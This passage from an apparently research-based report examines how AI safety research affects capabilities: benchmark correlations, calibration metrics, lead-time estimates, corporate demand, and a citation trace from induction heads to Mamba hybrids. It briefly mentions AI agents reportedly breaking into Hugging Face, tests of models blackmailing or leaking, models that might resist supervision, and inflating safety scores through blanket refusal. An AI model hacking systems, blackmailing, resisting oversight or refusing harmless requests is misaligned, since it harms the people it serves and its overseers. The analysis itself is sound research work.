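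The method covers only about half of the eight areas in this report. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmark. Weight security, formal verification and governance mostly don't concern a model's behavior, so they usually have no safety score to compare with capability.

### How the choice of metric can reverse a verdict

Calibration gives the clearest example. The Brier score from the previous section is the sum of two parts. If c is the confidence a model states and a(c) is how often it is right when it states that confidence, then

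Brier score = E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))]

where E means the average over the model's answers. The first part is calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual success. The second part, called refinement, shrinks as a model approaches perfect accuracy, even if its calibration does not improve. RMS calibration error is the square root of the first part alone.

The earlier model that was right 60 percent of the time, and always stated 60 percent confidence, has no calibration error, so its Brier score of 0.24 is all refinement. An overconfident model that is right 90 percent of the time but always states 100 percent confidence has an RMS calibration error of 0.10. Its Brier score is also 0.10, the sum of 0.01 from squared calibration error and 0.09 from refinement. Lower is better on both measures, so the overconfident model has the better Brier score despite its worse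 RMS calibration error.

Ren and colleagues found the same contrast in real models when they compared calibration with accuracy on the same questions, rather than with the capability score. On MMLU, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% using the Brier score and 20.1% using RMS calibration error. For image models on ImageNet, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%. A researcher could therefore call calibration a relabeled capability or a distinct safety property, depending on the formula used. The contrast is less sharp on some other tests. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, RMS calibration error had a correlation of 47.9%, above the 40% line, but this fell to −7.0% after the researchers rescaled the models' confidence.

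The Brier score is still a fair way to compare calibration methods on one fixed model, because accuracy stays about the same. It can be misleading when people use it to compare different models, whose accuracy may differ.

TruthfulQA has a similar problem. When chat models write their own answers and a judge scores only truthfulness, the correlation with general capability is 32.8%, because a model can score well by declining to comment. The correlation rises to 72.9% when the score also requires the answer to be informative.

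*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) later found the same dependence in R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what an AI agent did and picks out the unsafe ones. Across 20 models, the correlation with MMLU scores was 76% for the benchmark's official metric, F1, which depends on how well a model finds the unsafe records. It was only 16% for specificity, the share of harmless records that a model labels harmless. F1 also has a more basic flaw here, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

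A benchmark can also be mislabeled. BBQ tests for social bias with questions that invite stereotypes. In one version the text leaves the answer open, and in another it gives the answer, which turns the question into reading comprehension. Ren and colleagues found that scores had a correlation with general capability of −37.3% on the first version and 76.8% on the second, and noted that Google DeepMind had used the second as a safety metric. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that BBQ accuracy followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than it followed other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

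### How far the figures hold for other models

A capabilities correlation depends on the set of models tested as well as the benchmark. In the results above, the correlation for human-written jailbreaks is −79.2% for base models and −31.4% for chat models. One likely reason is that developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, while base models mostly get better at complying as they become more capable.

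Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers have also had more safety research to draw on, so a positive correlation could come from past safety work. A commenter called shash42 raised this objection to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes the team's findings. If developers began removing hazardous knowledge from their best models, the WMDP correlation could turn positive without any change to the benchmark. Someone could also choose the models to get a low correlation.

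The coauthor adamk agreed with much of this, including that the correlations do not show an intrinsic or causal connection. He or she wrote that the team did not claim that correlations found in one set of models would persist in more capable models or models with new safety techniques. TruthfulQA scores had already become more closely correlated with capability as models improved, and the team thought sycophancy scores might do the same. They advise recalculating the correlations regularly and, ideally, comparing only models made with similar training methods.

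Small samples are another source of error. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of 85% between R-Judge specificity and MMLU across nine models, but it fell to 16% across 20. Two of their safety benchmarks also appeared to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −64% across seven models, but the trade-off disappeared across 18. When they drew seven models at random from those 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

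They also compared capability, measured with MMLU and GPQA, with two other kinds of safety. Its correlation with refusing harmful requests under jailbreaks was 8% across 21 models and 34% across 41. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −44% across 21 models and −16% across 40. These estimates are too uncertain to establish that either correlation changed. Still, the jailbreak figures give little support to assuming that the negative correlations of 2024 apply to newer models.

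The evidence for the capability score itself is stronger. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one general factor explained 75 percent of the variance in 156 models' results on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first principal component explained 90 percent across 19 models and five benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks with different labels, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlate as strongly as those with the same label. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) warns that principal component analysis summarizes scores but does not give a testable model of the abilities behind them. A ranker can reasonably use the score to order models without assuming that it measures a single underlying ability.

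Safety scores are much less unified than capability scores. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected responses to eight safety benchmarks from up to 192 models. A single factor explained only 47 percent of the variance between models, while three factors, named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 percent. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer could raise a model's average safety score just by making it refuse more often.

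Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often correlate weakly with each other. Two tests of "bias" or "refusal" may reward different behavior. One benchmark's correlation with general capability is therefore weak evidence about a whole research area, and an average over the area could hide the most important differences between benchmarks.

### Why a correlation does not measure an externality

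A capabilities correlation shows whether more capable models have better safety scores. A capability externality is the effect of safety research on capability, so ranking research areas by their correlations does not rank them by their externalities.

Anomaly detection can depend heavily on general capability even when research on detection adds nothing to capability. Along the trendline from the first section, detection improves as accuracy rises. But a researcher who adds a better detector to a finished classifier improves detection without changing accuracy, which moves the classifier straight up the plot.

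A low or negative correlation doesn't rule out an externality either. In the 2024 results, models did not become more resistant to jailbreaks just by becoming more capable, but a defense that works could still lead a company to release a product sooner. The −87.5% correlation for WMDP also doesn't mean that research on hazardous knowledge slows AI down. Researchers still have to compare models with and without the safety method to find a direct externality, and they need evidence about buyers and developers to find an indirect one.

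The correlation is more informative about S, the safety benefit in S − x·A. If a safety property improves whenever models become more capable, ordinary progress may deliver much of the benefit without any safety research. adamk and colleagues would therefore leave such properties to capability researchers and concentrate on problems that remain as models grow. They acknowledge that this advice depends on the benchmark measuring the right property. MT-Bench scores, for example, may rise with capability even if rare, dangerous misunderstandings of instructions become no less likely.

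A high correlation can also give safety researchers an incentive to improve general capabilities. If a team's success depends on a benchmark that has an 80% correlation with capabilities, making the model more capable is an obvious way to succeed. The team could agree to hold the model fixed, but Ren and colleagues think such norms are weak. Early research on whether image classifiers can cope with blur and noise used metrics that corrected for general accuracy, but later researchers gradually switched to metrics that didn't. Ren and colleagues recommend metrics with the correction built in, such as RMS calibration error. A high correlation is a reason to check a project for direct externalities, though it doesn't show that there are any.

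### How much safety research depends on capable models

A 2026 analysis addressed a related question, whether safety research needs the most advanced models. It covered 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from annual reviews of technical AI safety. A language model scored 477 of them on how much their central result depended on frontier models (the most capable at the time) and found too little evidence to score the other 44.

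| Score | Meaning | Share of the 477 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result does not depend on experiments with AI models | 12.4% |
| 2 | Models behind the frontier are enough | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models help, but the main result also appears in weaker ones | 32.9% |
| 4 | The result needs a frontier model | 2.7% |

The median score was 3 for evaluations and benchmarks, 2 for interpretability, and 1 for theory. None of the 43 theory contributions scored above 2. Control and monitoring, which includes ways of supervising models that might resist, had the largest share of frontier-dependent work, at 8.9 percent. Among the most cited quarter of contributions, 7.3 percent were frontier-dependent and the median score rose from 2 to 3.

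The finding that few contributions scored 4 is more reliable than the division between 2s and 3s. The analyst checked ten ratings by hand and disagreed with five, each by one level at the boundary between 2 and 3. Even when the instructions encouraged high ratings, only 5 of 100 sampled contributions scored 4. However, the reviews omit unpublished work inside AI companies, where dependence on frontier models is probably most common.

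These scores measure how much safety research depends on capable models, not how much it advances capabilities, so they do not rank areas by externality either. A theorem about learning needs no frontier model, but it might show developers how to train one more cheaply. An evaluation may need the strongest model available without improving it. A low score for theory therefore does not indicate whether theory is safe to publish, and the higher scores for evaluations are not evidence that they do harm.

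The analysis is more relevant to the claim that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study the dangers. Only 13 of the 477 contributions needed a frontier model for their central result, which supports Hendrycks and Mazeika's reply that there is plenty to do without one. The argument for access to strong models is better for research on evaluations and control, but needing access to an existing model is not a reason to build a more capable one.

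## Commercial demand and what companies would have done anyway

People often use a shortcut to judge safety research, asking whether companies would pay for the result, because benchmark scores cannot show whether a method helps a company sell its products. If companies would pay, the work probably helps them build or sell AI, which suggests a high capability externality. They would probably also have done it themselves, which suggests a low counterfactual impact. Both are reasons for someone who wants to reduce risk to work on something else.

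*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026) gives an economic version of this argument. Safety work protects a company's brand and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation, so the company funds it until another dollar spent on safety is worth no more to the company than another dollar spent on capabilities. If a charity pays for work that the company would have funded, the company can spend the savings elsewhere, probably on racing faster, and the charity achieves roughly nothing for safety. The essay treats the extra racing as a minor harm because companies' safety budgets are small.

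This model assumes that companies notice all the safety work that would pay for itself, but they may miss some. A company also has little reason to pay for research that its competitors can copy for free, even if the whole industry would benefit. The essay makes an exception for work that reduces the risk of human extinction but adds little to profits. It also accepts that people who care about that risk may do a job better than a company's other hires would.

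### How much time a result saves

Low counterfactual impact can offset a high capability externality. A researcher who produces a result that is very valuable to companies will still have only a small effect on the pace of AI if the companies would have had it a month later anyway.

A simple estimate is

time saved ≈ g × L

where g is the fractional increase in the pace of AI progress and L is the lead time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a safety method raises the pace by 5 percent and that others would have found it six months later. During those six months the field makes 5 percent more progress than it otherwise would have, which is about nine days' worth (0.05 × 182.5). After that the pace is the same either way, so the field stays about nine days ahead.

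The same calculation for other illustrative values gives:

| Increase in pace | Lead time of 1 month | 6 months | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.3 days | 2 days | 11 days |
| 5 percent | 1.5 days | 9 days | 55 days |
| 20 percent | 6 days | 37 days | 219 days |

A result that speeds up progress by 20 percent, but that others would have found within a month, saves less time than a 1 percent speedup that nobody else would have found for three years. Commercial demand is evidence of both a large speedup (g) and a short wait before others would have found the result (L), so we can't infer the size of g × L from demand alone.

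The formula fits results that speed up research, for example by bringing in revenue that pays for more experiments. A one-time improvement to models that doesn't speed up later research has a more limited effect, because other developers catch up completely when they find the same method. Only systems built during the lead time arrive earlier than they otherwise would have.

The increase in pace is hard to estimate. A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) suggested that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. The critic put total investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes the increase 2 to 5 percent. If progress sped up by the same percentage for a year, that would save 7 to 18 days. Christiano guessed less than a week, and mentioned diminishing returns and the importance of skilled people as factors. The critic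 expected ChatGPT to bring advanced AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, partly because more of the new money would go directly toward building it. The percentage increase in investment is therefore a poor substitute for g.

Similar arithmetic appears in recent models of deliberate slowdowns. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the company's next model, while other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The formula would give the same delay if the pace fell by 5 to 7 percent for six weeks.

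Repeated changes have larger effects. Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland expects that doing this with every model while AI was automating AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The formula covers a single result, so for an area that keeps producing useful results, the effects of all of them must be added up.

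### Lead time shrinks the benefit too

A short lead time also reduces the safety benefit. Let s be the reduction in risk for each month that a safety result arrives early. Then S = s·L and A = g·L, and the net benefit from the first section becomes

S − x·A = L(s − x·g)

The lead time multiplies both benefit and cost, so it cancels from their ratio, s/(x·g). For example, if s is 1, x is 3 and g is 0.05, a six-month lead gives a benefit of 6 and a cost of 0.9, while a one-month lead gives a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.15. The ratio is about 6.7 in both cases. A shorter lead time therefore reduces a project's net benefit or net harm, but it cannot make a harmful project beneficial.

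"Others would have done it anyway" is therefore a weak defense of a project. If it is true, the project does less harm, but the researcher could probably have spent the time on work that others would have taken longer to get to.

The ratio can change if early work has value that lasts after others catch up. One commenter told Christiano that if RLHF was inevitable, his work on it must have been neutral. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner matters a lot", and that making things happen sooner is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. Doing RLHF early let researchers start on the next problem, and Christiano also hoped to steer developers toward a cleaner method than they would have chosen.

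In this case the head start was less useful than planned. Christiano concedes that most of the follow-up work did not go well with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and seemed to start working only later. He had expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to show interesting results in models about a hundred times smaller than those the methods turned out to need. Safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suited small models.

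Some harms also outlast the lead time. Christiano's critic worried that ChatGPT would draw more companies into the race. A company that hired a thousand researchers in response would probably keep them, even if a similar product would have appeared six months later anyway.

### Conjecture's reply

Christiano argued that as RLHF became more important commercially, it became more certain that others would develop it. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI company Conjecture objects that people who reason this way underestimate how long others would have taken. Few researchers worked at the frontier of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so an obvious improvement could go unused for years. Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning. A small circle of people around the text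 game AI Dungeon knew about it a few years before it became widely known and laboratories began training models to do it.

The history of RLHF gives this some support. Christiano's critic pointed out that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to set up its own RLHF training between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic did not count Anthropic as independent evidence, because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good without the earlier safety work. The critic answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety.

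People disagree about who counts as "others" when estimating whether others would have done the work anyway. If ten safety teams all expect one another to do the work, each can truthfully say that its own counterfactual impact is small, even though none of the work would happen if all ten refrained. It makes sense for a single researcher choosing a project to count everyone who might do it, but a funder or community setting a rule for all its members should count only people who would ignore the rule.

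Forty independent projects that each speed up capabilities by nine days would together speed them up by about a year. This is a reason to count small accelerations, but it doesn't show that they outweigh the projects' safety benefits, which also add up.

Conjecture makes a weaker argument from exponential growth, which is that a small early gain can bring catastrophe significantly closer. Suppose that capability doubles every year and someone raises it by 5 percent today. The field then reaches every later level about 26 days sooner, even though the gap in capability keeps growing. The time saved would grow only if the gain also raised the growth rate, for example by attracting investors.

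Finally, Conjecture wants a much higher burden of proof for work that advances capabilities. Such work brings money, publications and prestige, so people will find plausible arguments for it more easily than against it. Any one group can also go ahead without the consent of the rest. The concern about biased arguments seems right about lead times in particular, since a researcher who wants to publish has an incentive to guess that someone else is close behind. Researchers could name the likely rivals, and when those rivals would get the same result, before starting the work. That would at least give others a forecast to check.

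Lead times for commercially useful work are probably shorter now than when Conjecture wrote in February 2023, because many more people and companies are looking for it. Obscure ideas may still go unnoticed for years.

### Why companies pay for safety work

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It also considers three reasons a company might do each kind of work: reputation, regulation and making its systems more useful.

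A company's reason for funding safety research affects the size of the externality. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model ("unlearning") can protect a company's reputation and help it comply with privacy law, but Delaney and colleagues don't expect it to make AI systems more useful, except that less risky systems can be used in more settings. RLHF makes systems far more helpful to users. Both can attract company money, so the shortcut at the start of this section would treat them alike, but RLHF is much more likely to speed up AI.

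Robustness lets companies sell AI for higher-stakes uses, and Delaney and colleagues call it key to further commercialization. They expect interpretability to help companies design better systems, but indirectly and in ways that are hard to predict. Safety evaluations help companies satisfy regulators, though companies also have an incentive to make the evaluations too easy to pass.

Demand varies within areas as well. Delaney and colleagues put RLHF and debate in one category, but expect companies to concentrate on techniques like RLHF that pay off quickly. They identify three kinds of work with few or no company papers and little prospect of stronger incentives:

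- Model organisms of misalignment, which are simple AI systems that researchers deliberately build to show a dangerous trait.
- Multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks when AI systems interact.
- Safety by design, which includes AI with mathematical guarantees and the theory of agents.

Someone who wants a long lead time could start with these gaps. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) identifies another, finding that corporate research concentrates on alignment and testing before release, while effects on users and society remain neglected.

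### Critch's forecasts and the conference counts

Critch predicted in 2020 that by 2030 preference learning would not be neglected at all, robustness and interpretability would be only slightly neglected, and agent foundations would remain very neglected. This was largely because of commercial demand for preference learning and robustness, and because Critch expected interpretability to become a crucial bottleneck in many companies' product development. There was no such demand for agent foundations, and Critch thought about half of the world's progress in it came from one small nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

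A 2026 count provides an early test. A language model classified the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), excluding NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. It identified 2,328 safety papers, whose share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. The table compares the main safety areas with the closest categories in the work of Delaney and colleagues.

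| Area | Conference safety papers, 2019–2026 | Company papers, 2022 to mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 19 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 31, including scalable oversight |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 10, including other robustness |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Included under alignment training |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 9, including other safety evaluations |
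| Agent foundations | 27 | 2, including other safety by design |
| Policy and governance | 26 | Not covered |

The pattern fits Critch's forecasts. Interpretability overtook adversarial robustness as the largest area in 2023, and agent foundations remains tiny. Critch may have underestimated how neglected agent foundations would be, since Delaney and colleagues note that MIRI has moved away from it.

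But the test is loose. Critch's neglect scores reflect missing progress, so even 657 papers could be too few for a very hard problem. The categories also differ, since Critch scored robustness to changing conditions, while the conference category covers deliberate attacks. "Alignment training" is only the nearest match to preference learning.

The counts provide even less evidence about the commercial reasons behind the forecasts. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was retrievable, only 150 had a tracked safety organization or funder behind them, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. This fits an older forecast in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that academia would eventually do far more safety research than the effective altruism movement, which funded much of the early work. It also suggests that many people outside the dedicated safety community would produce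 conference-style safety research anyway, which shortens lead times. But most of these people don't work for AI companies. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the roughly 2,300 retrievable safety papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51, which is only about a tenth of the total even if no paper is counted twice.

Academics choose topics partly for convenience. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability suits universities because it leads to publishable papers and does not require the largest models. Companies keep some of their most valuable work private because a technique that makes models both safer and more capable could help a competitor, and details of a defense could help attackers. Robustness may therefore be less neglected than its paper count suggests. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that safety research is increasingly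 done at companies and well-funded nonprofits, which can move faster than universities.

Counting papers at machine-learning conferences is a poor way to measure policy research, and the count has no category for weight security or formal verification. Evaluations make up 2 percent of the conference papers but 11 percent of the company papers. Part of that difference exists because the company category is broader, but it still suggests that conference counts understate companies' interest in evaluations.

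### Better evidence of demand

Company spending by area would be a better measure, but AI companies seldom publish such figures. Job postings are easier to collect, and an advertised salary shows that a company expects the work to be worth paying for. But postings are hard to sort by area, because an "alignment researcher" could work in almost any of the technical areas.

*AI safety needs startups* argues that a startup's sales show whether anyone wants its product, whereas a nonprofit can survive for years by persuading grantmakers. The essay treats this as a reason to commercialize safety research. For someone ranking externalities, sales are also a reason to look for an indirect externality. They do not show how much the product reduces catastrophic risk or how soon a competitor would have offered it.

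The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire, an interpretability startup that Anthropic had backed. The talks took place while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches that summer. They are stronger evidence of demand than hundreds of conference papers, though weaker evidence than a completed purchase would be. They support Critch's forecast that companies would want interpretability, but the circumstances suggest that OpenAI wanted to explain a failure at least as much as to speed up product development.

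In one of those breaches, in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Assessing the impact of safety work* argues that the incident greatly increased companies' commercial incentives to invest in safety and security. Earlier measures of demand, including the 2024 survey of company papers, may therefore be too low.

The essay also compares safety effort to a thermostat. Visible failures worry companies and governments more, which leads to more safety work and fewer failures, and then the worry fades. Safety work that prevents a visible failure may therefore reduce later safety work, even if nobody else would have done the same project. The essay concludes that preventing some early warning signs could be slightly harmful, because a frightening but contained incident might lead to a treaty. This conclusion depends on the incident staying contained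 and on governments responding well. A funder who is unsure of either has good reason to keep paying for prevention.

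## Tracing safety papers into capability research and products

Commercial demand suggests what companies might want from safety research. A researcher can find out what they have used by tracing a safety paper's ideas through later work until those ideas reach a product or disappear.

### The procedure

1. Choose a safety paper and write down what others could take from it, such as a method, a test, a dataset (GPQA, for example) or a finding.
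2. Collect the papers that cite it, using a database such as Semantic Scholar.
3. Separate use from mere mention. Semantic Scholar labels citations as background, use of methods or comparison of results, and marks some as highly influential. The labels narrow the list, but someone still has to read the passages. A good test is whether the later paper's design or experiments would have been different if its authors had never seen the earlier one.
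4. Do the same for each paper that used the work, then search model reports, product documents and published code.
5. Ask what developers would have used instead, how much worse it would have been, and how soon they would have found something as good.

The first four steps can establish influence. Counterfactual impact depends on the fifth, which is much harder because it concerns events that didn't happen.

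### The starting point: induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) is an interpretability paper from Anthropic. The team hoped that understanding how language models work internally would help fix current safety problems and anticipate later ones.

Most language models are Transformers, which process text as tokens (words or parts of words) and use a mechanism called attention to use information from earlier tokens. Attention is divided into parts called heads, and an induction head is one that continues repeated patterns. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. Another head has already marked each token with the token before it, so "Lovelace" carries the mark "Ada". The induction head matches the second "Ada" to that mark and makes "Lovelace" a more likely next word.

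Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. In the simplest small models, removing the heads eliminated almost all of it. For large models, their evidence was only correlational, mainly that the heads formed during the same short period of training in which in-context learning improved sharply. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later supported the idea in somewhat larger models. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial sequences no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

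### H3 turns the finding into a test

Attention is expensive because it compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. State space models avoid this by keeping a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updating it at each token:

hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ  and  yₜ = C·hₜ

Here xₜ is the current input, hₜ is the state, yₜ is the output, and A, B and C are numbers that the model learns in training. The amount of computation rises nearly in proportion to the length of the text. But in 2022 these models were still worse than Transformers at predicting language.

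In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two artificial tasks to look for the reason. In the induction task, a model must recall which token followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and must answer "2". They cited Olsson and colleagues' argument that variants of these tasks account for most in-context learning, but credited associative recall itself to a 2016 paper.

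Existing state space models did poorly on the tasks, so Fu and colleagues designed a new layer, H3, to solve them. H3 combines two state space models. One stores recent tokens, so the layer can detect that "2" came just after "a". The other stores the "2" until "a" appears again. Fu and colleagues used the earlier work rather than just mentioning it, because the failures on these tasks determined what H3 had to do.

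The table compares H3 with two older state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| GSS | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
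| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | (all layers use attention) |

H3 nearly matched the Transformer without using any attention. The last column is more relevant to later products, which keep some attention layers. H3 led GSS by 3.0 points without attention but by only 0.2 when both models had two attention layers. With those layers, GSS, which had failed both tests, was almost as good as H3, which was designed to pass them, at least in models of about 125 million parameters.

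H3 also resembles a model in the Anthropic paper, but the resemblance is not enough to show that Fu and colleagues borrowed the idea. To test their theory, Olsson and colleagues had altered a Transformer so that each token carried some information about the one before it, and even one-layer models then learned in context. H3 gets a similar effect by shifting its inputs. Fu and colleagues say the layer was loosely inspired by linear attention, an older approximation of attention that needs less compute.

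### Hyena and Mamba

In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues borrowed both the layer and the approach. H3 is a special case of their Hyena design, and they describe their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", citing Olsson and colleagues among others. Hyena scored 97.2 percent on associative recall with 131,000 tokens, while the four other attention-free designs they tested, including H3, scored at most 2.3 percent. At 355 million parameters, Hyena predicted text as well as a Transformer with about 20 percent less training computation, but it saved almost none at the smallest size they tested.

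They also found that models ranked in the same order on the artificial tasks as on a large collection of real text. Researchers could therefore screen designs on these tasks, which take little compute, before doing a full training run.

Mamba, which Gu and Dao (2023) introduced, is the most important link to current products. Earlier state space models treated every token by the same fixed rule, so they could not choose what to remember. Mamba lets the rule depend on the token. In its simplest form,

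hₜ = (1 − gₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + gₜ·xₜ

where the model computes gₜ, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. If gₜ is near 0, the model ignores the token and keeps its memory. If gₜ is near 1, it replaces its memory with the token.

Gu and Dao motivated this change with the induction task and with selective copying, in which a model has to reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among filler. An older state space model scored 18.3 percent on selective copying. Putting it inside H3's structure raised the score to 57.0 percent, while adding selection without that structure raised it to 97.0 percent. H3 contributed to Mamba's design, which combines H3's structure with a standard Transformer component, but selection improved the score on this test more than H3's structure did.

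After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba solved the induction task perfectly on sequences of about a million tokens. A Mamba language model with about 3 billion parameters matched Transformers twice its size and generated text about five times as fast as Transformers of similar size.

### Hybrid models in 2025 and 2026

Mamba has survived in large models, in hybrids that combine it with attention. Few new architectures do, so it would have been reasonable to dismiss H3 in 2023. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models that mostly alternate Mamba-2 layers, from a later paper by Dao and Gu, with mixture-of-experts layers, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The models also have a few attention layers.

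*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the smallest model, which has 31.6 billion parameters and builds on two earlier NVIDIA hybrids. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the largest, with 550 billion parameters, generates text five times as fast as other leading open models with similar accuracy. NVIDIA kept the hybrid design for its October release, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Other companies also sell or release hybrids, including IBM with Granite 4.0.

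The link from Mamba to these products is therefore firm, but the induction-heads paper should not get credit for the fivefold speedup. NVIDIA also attributes the speed to other techniques. According to the Nemotron 3 report, Mamba-2 was chosen because it needs only a fixed amount of memory while generating text, whereas attention needs more with every token. State space models had that advantage before anyone tested them on induction.

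Recall, the skill that H3 was meant to supply, still depends heavily on attention in these hybrids. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that attention layers do the lookup, while Mamba-2 and similar layers help determine what to look up. Designers still use recall to decide how much attention to keep. For example, *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compares models with 3 to 24 linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer and measures their recall on long texts.

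### What developers would have used instead

H3 and Mamba grew out of work on state space models that began well before 2022. Gu, Dao and two other members of the H3 team, Atri Rudra and Christopher Ré, published some of the underlying mathematics in 2020. The H3 and Mamba teams had strong reasons to close the gap with Transformers whether or not Anthropic published anything.

Suitable tests also existed. *Zoology* (2023) traces research on associative recall to 1969 and lists neural-network papers that used versions of the task from 2014 onward. Gu and Dao acknowledge that selective copying had appeared in 2019 under another name, and show that selection generalizes the gates of older recurrent networks. Olsson and colleagues added a reason to think that a toy copying task mattered for real language. Without that reason, architecture researchers might have taken longer to focus on recall,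 but they would probably have noticed the weakness once they compared the models' errors on ordinary text.

The approach, which *Zoology* calls mechanistic design, uses explanations of how networks work to design new ones. It may have mattered more than any one architecture. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) extended it to a set of small tests for different skills. If such tests reliably predict the results of large training runs, they reduce the compute needed for every later architecture search. Interpretability research deserves some of the credit for that, although architecture researchers had used artificial tasks before.

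On this evidence, the influence is clear, but the acceleration was probably small. If hybrids raise the pace of AI progress by 2 percent and the Anthropic paper brought them forward by two months, the g × L formula from the previous section gives a saving of about 1.2 days. If the paper brought them forward by a year, the saving is about a week. Both inputs are guesses, and the trace cannot determine how much hybrids raise the pace of progress.

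### What citation statistics add

Tracing a single paper takes a lot of reading, so statistics for whole areas would be useful. No published study appears to count how often capability papers cite each area of safety research, though existing studies cover related questions.

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map of science from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that groups papers into clusters by their citation links. They searched the map for safety keywords, then read titles and abstracts and discarded clusters in which fewer than 40 percent of the papers seemed relevant.

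| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant to the area, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79–96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79–86% |
| Reward learning (inferring goals from people) | 3 | 4,039 | 62–81% |

The reward-learning estimates are uncertain, because the report's main text gives 81 percent for the cluster and an appendix gives 56 percent. But the clusters show which research each area is close to. Reward learning was mixed with robotics, and much of the work seemed intended to make robots more responsive to their users rather than to improve safety.

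The main problem for tracing is that selection could exclude the safety papers with the largest externalities. Citations determine the clusters, so safety papers that capability researchers cite heavily may end up in capability clusters, which the 40 percent rule excludes. Toner and Acharya mention this possibility for reward-learning papers that use deep reinforcement learning. They also rejected a language-processing cluster in which they could not cleanly separate research on how models represent language from research on performance.

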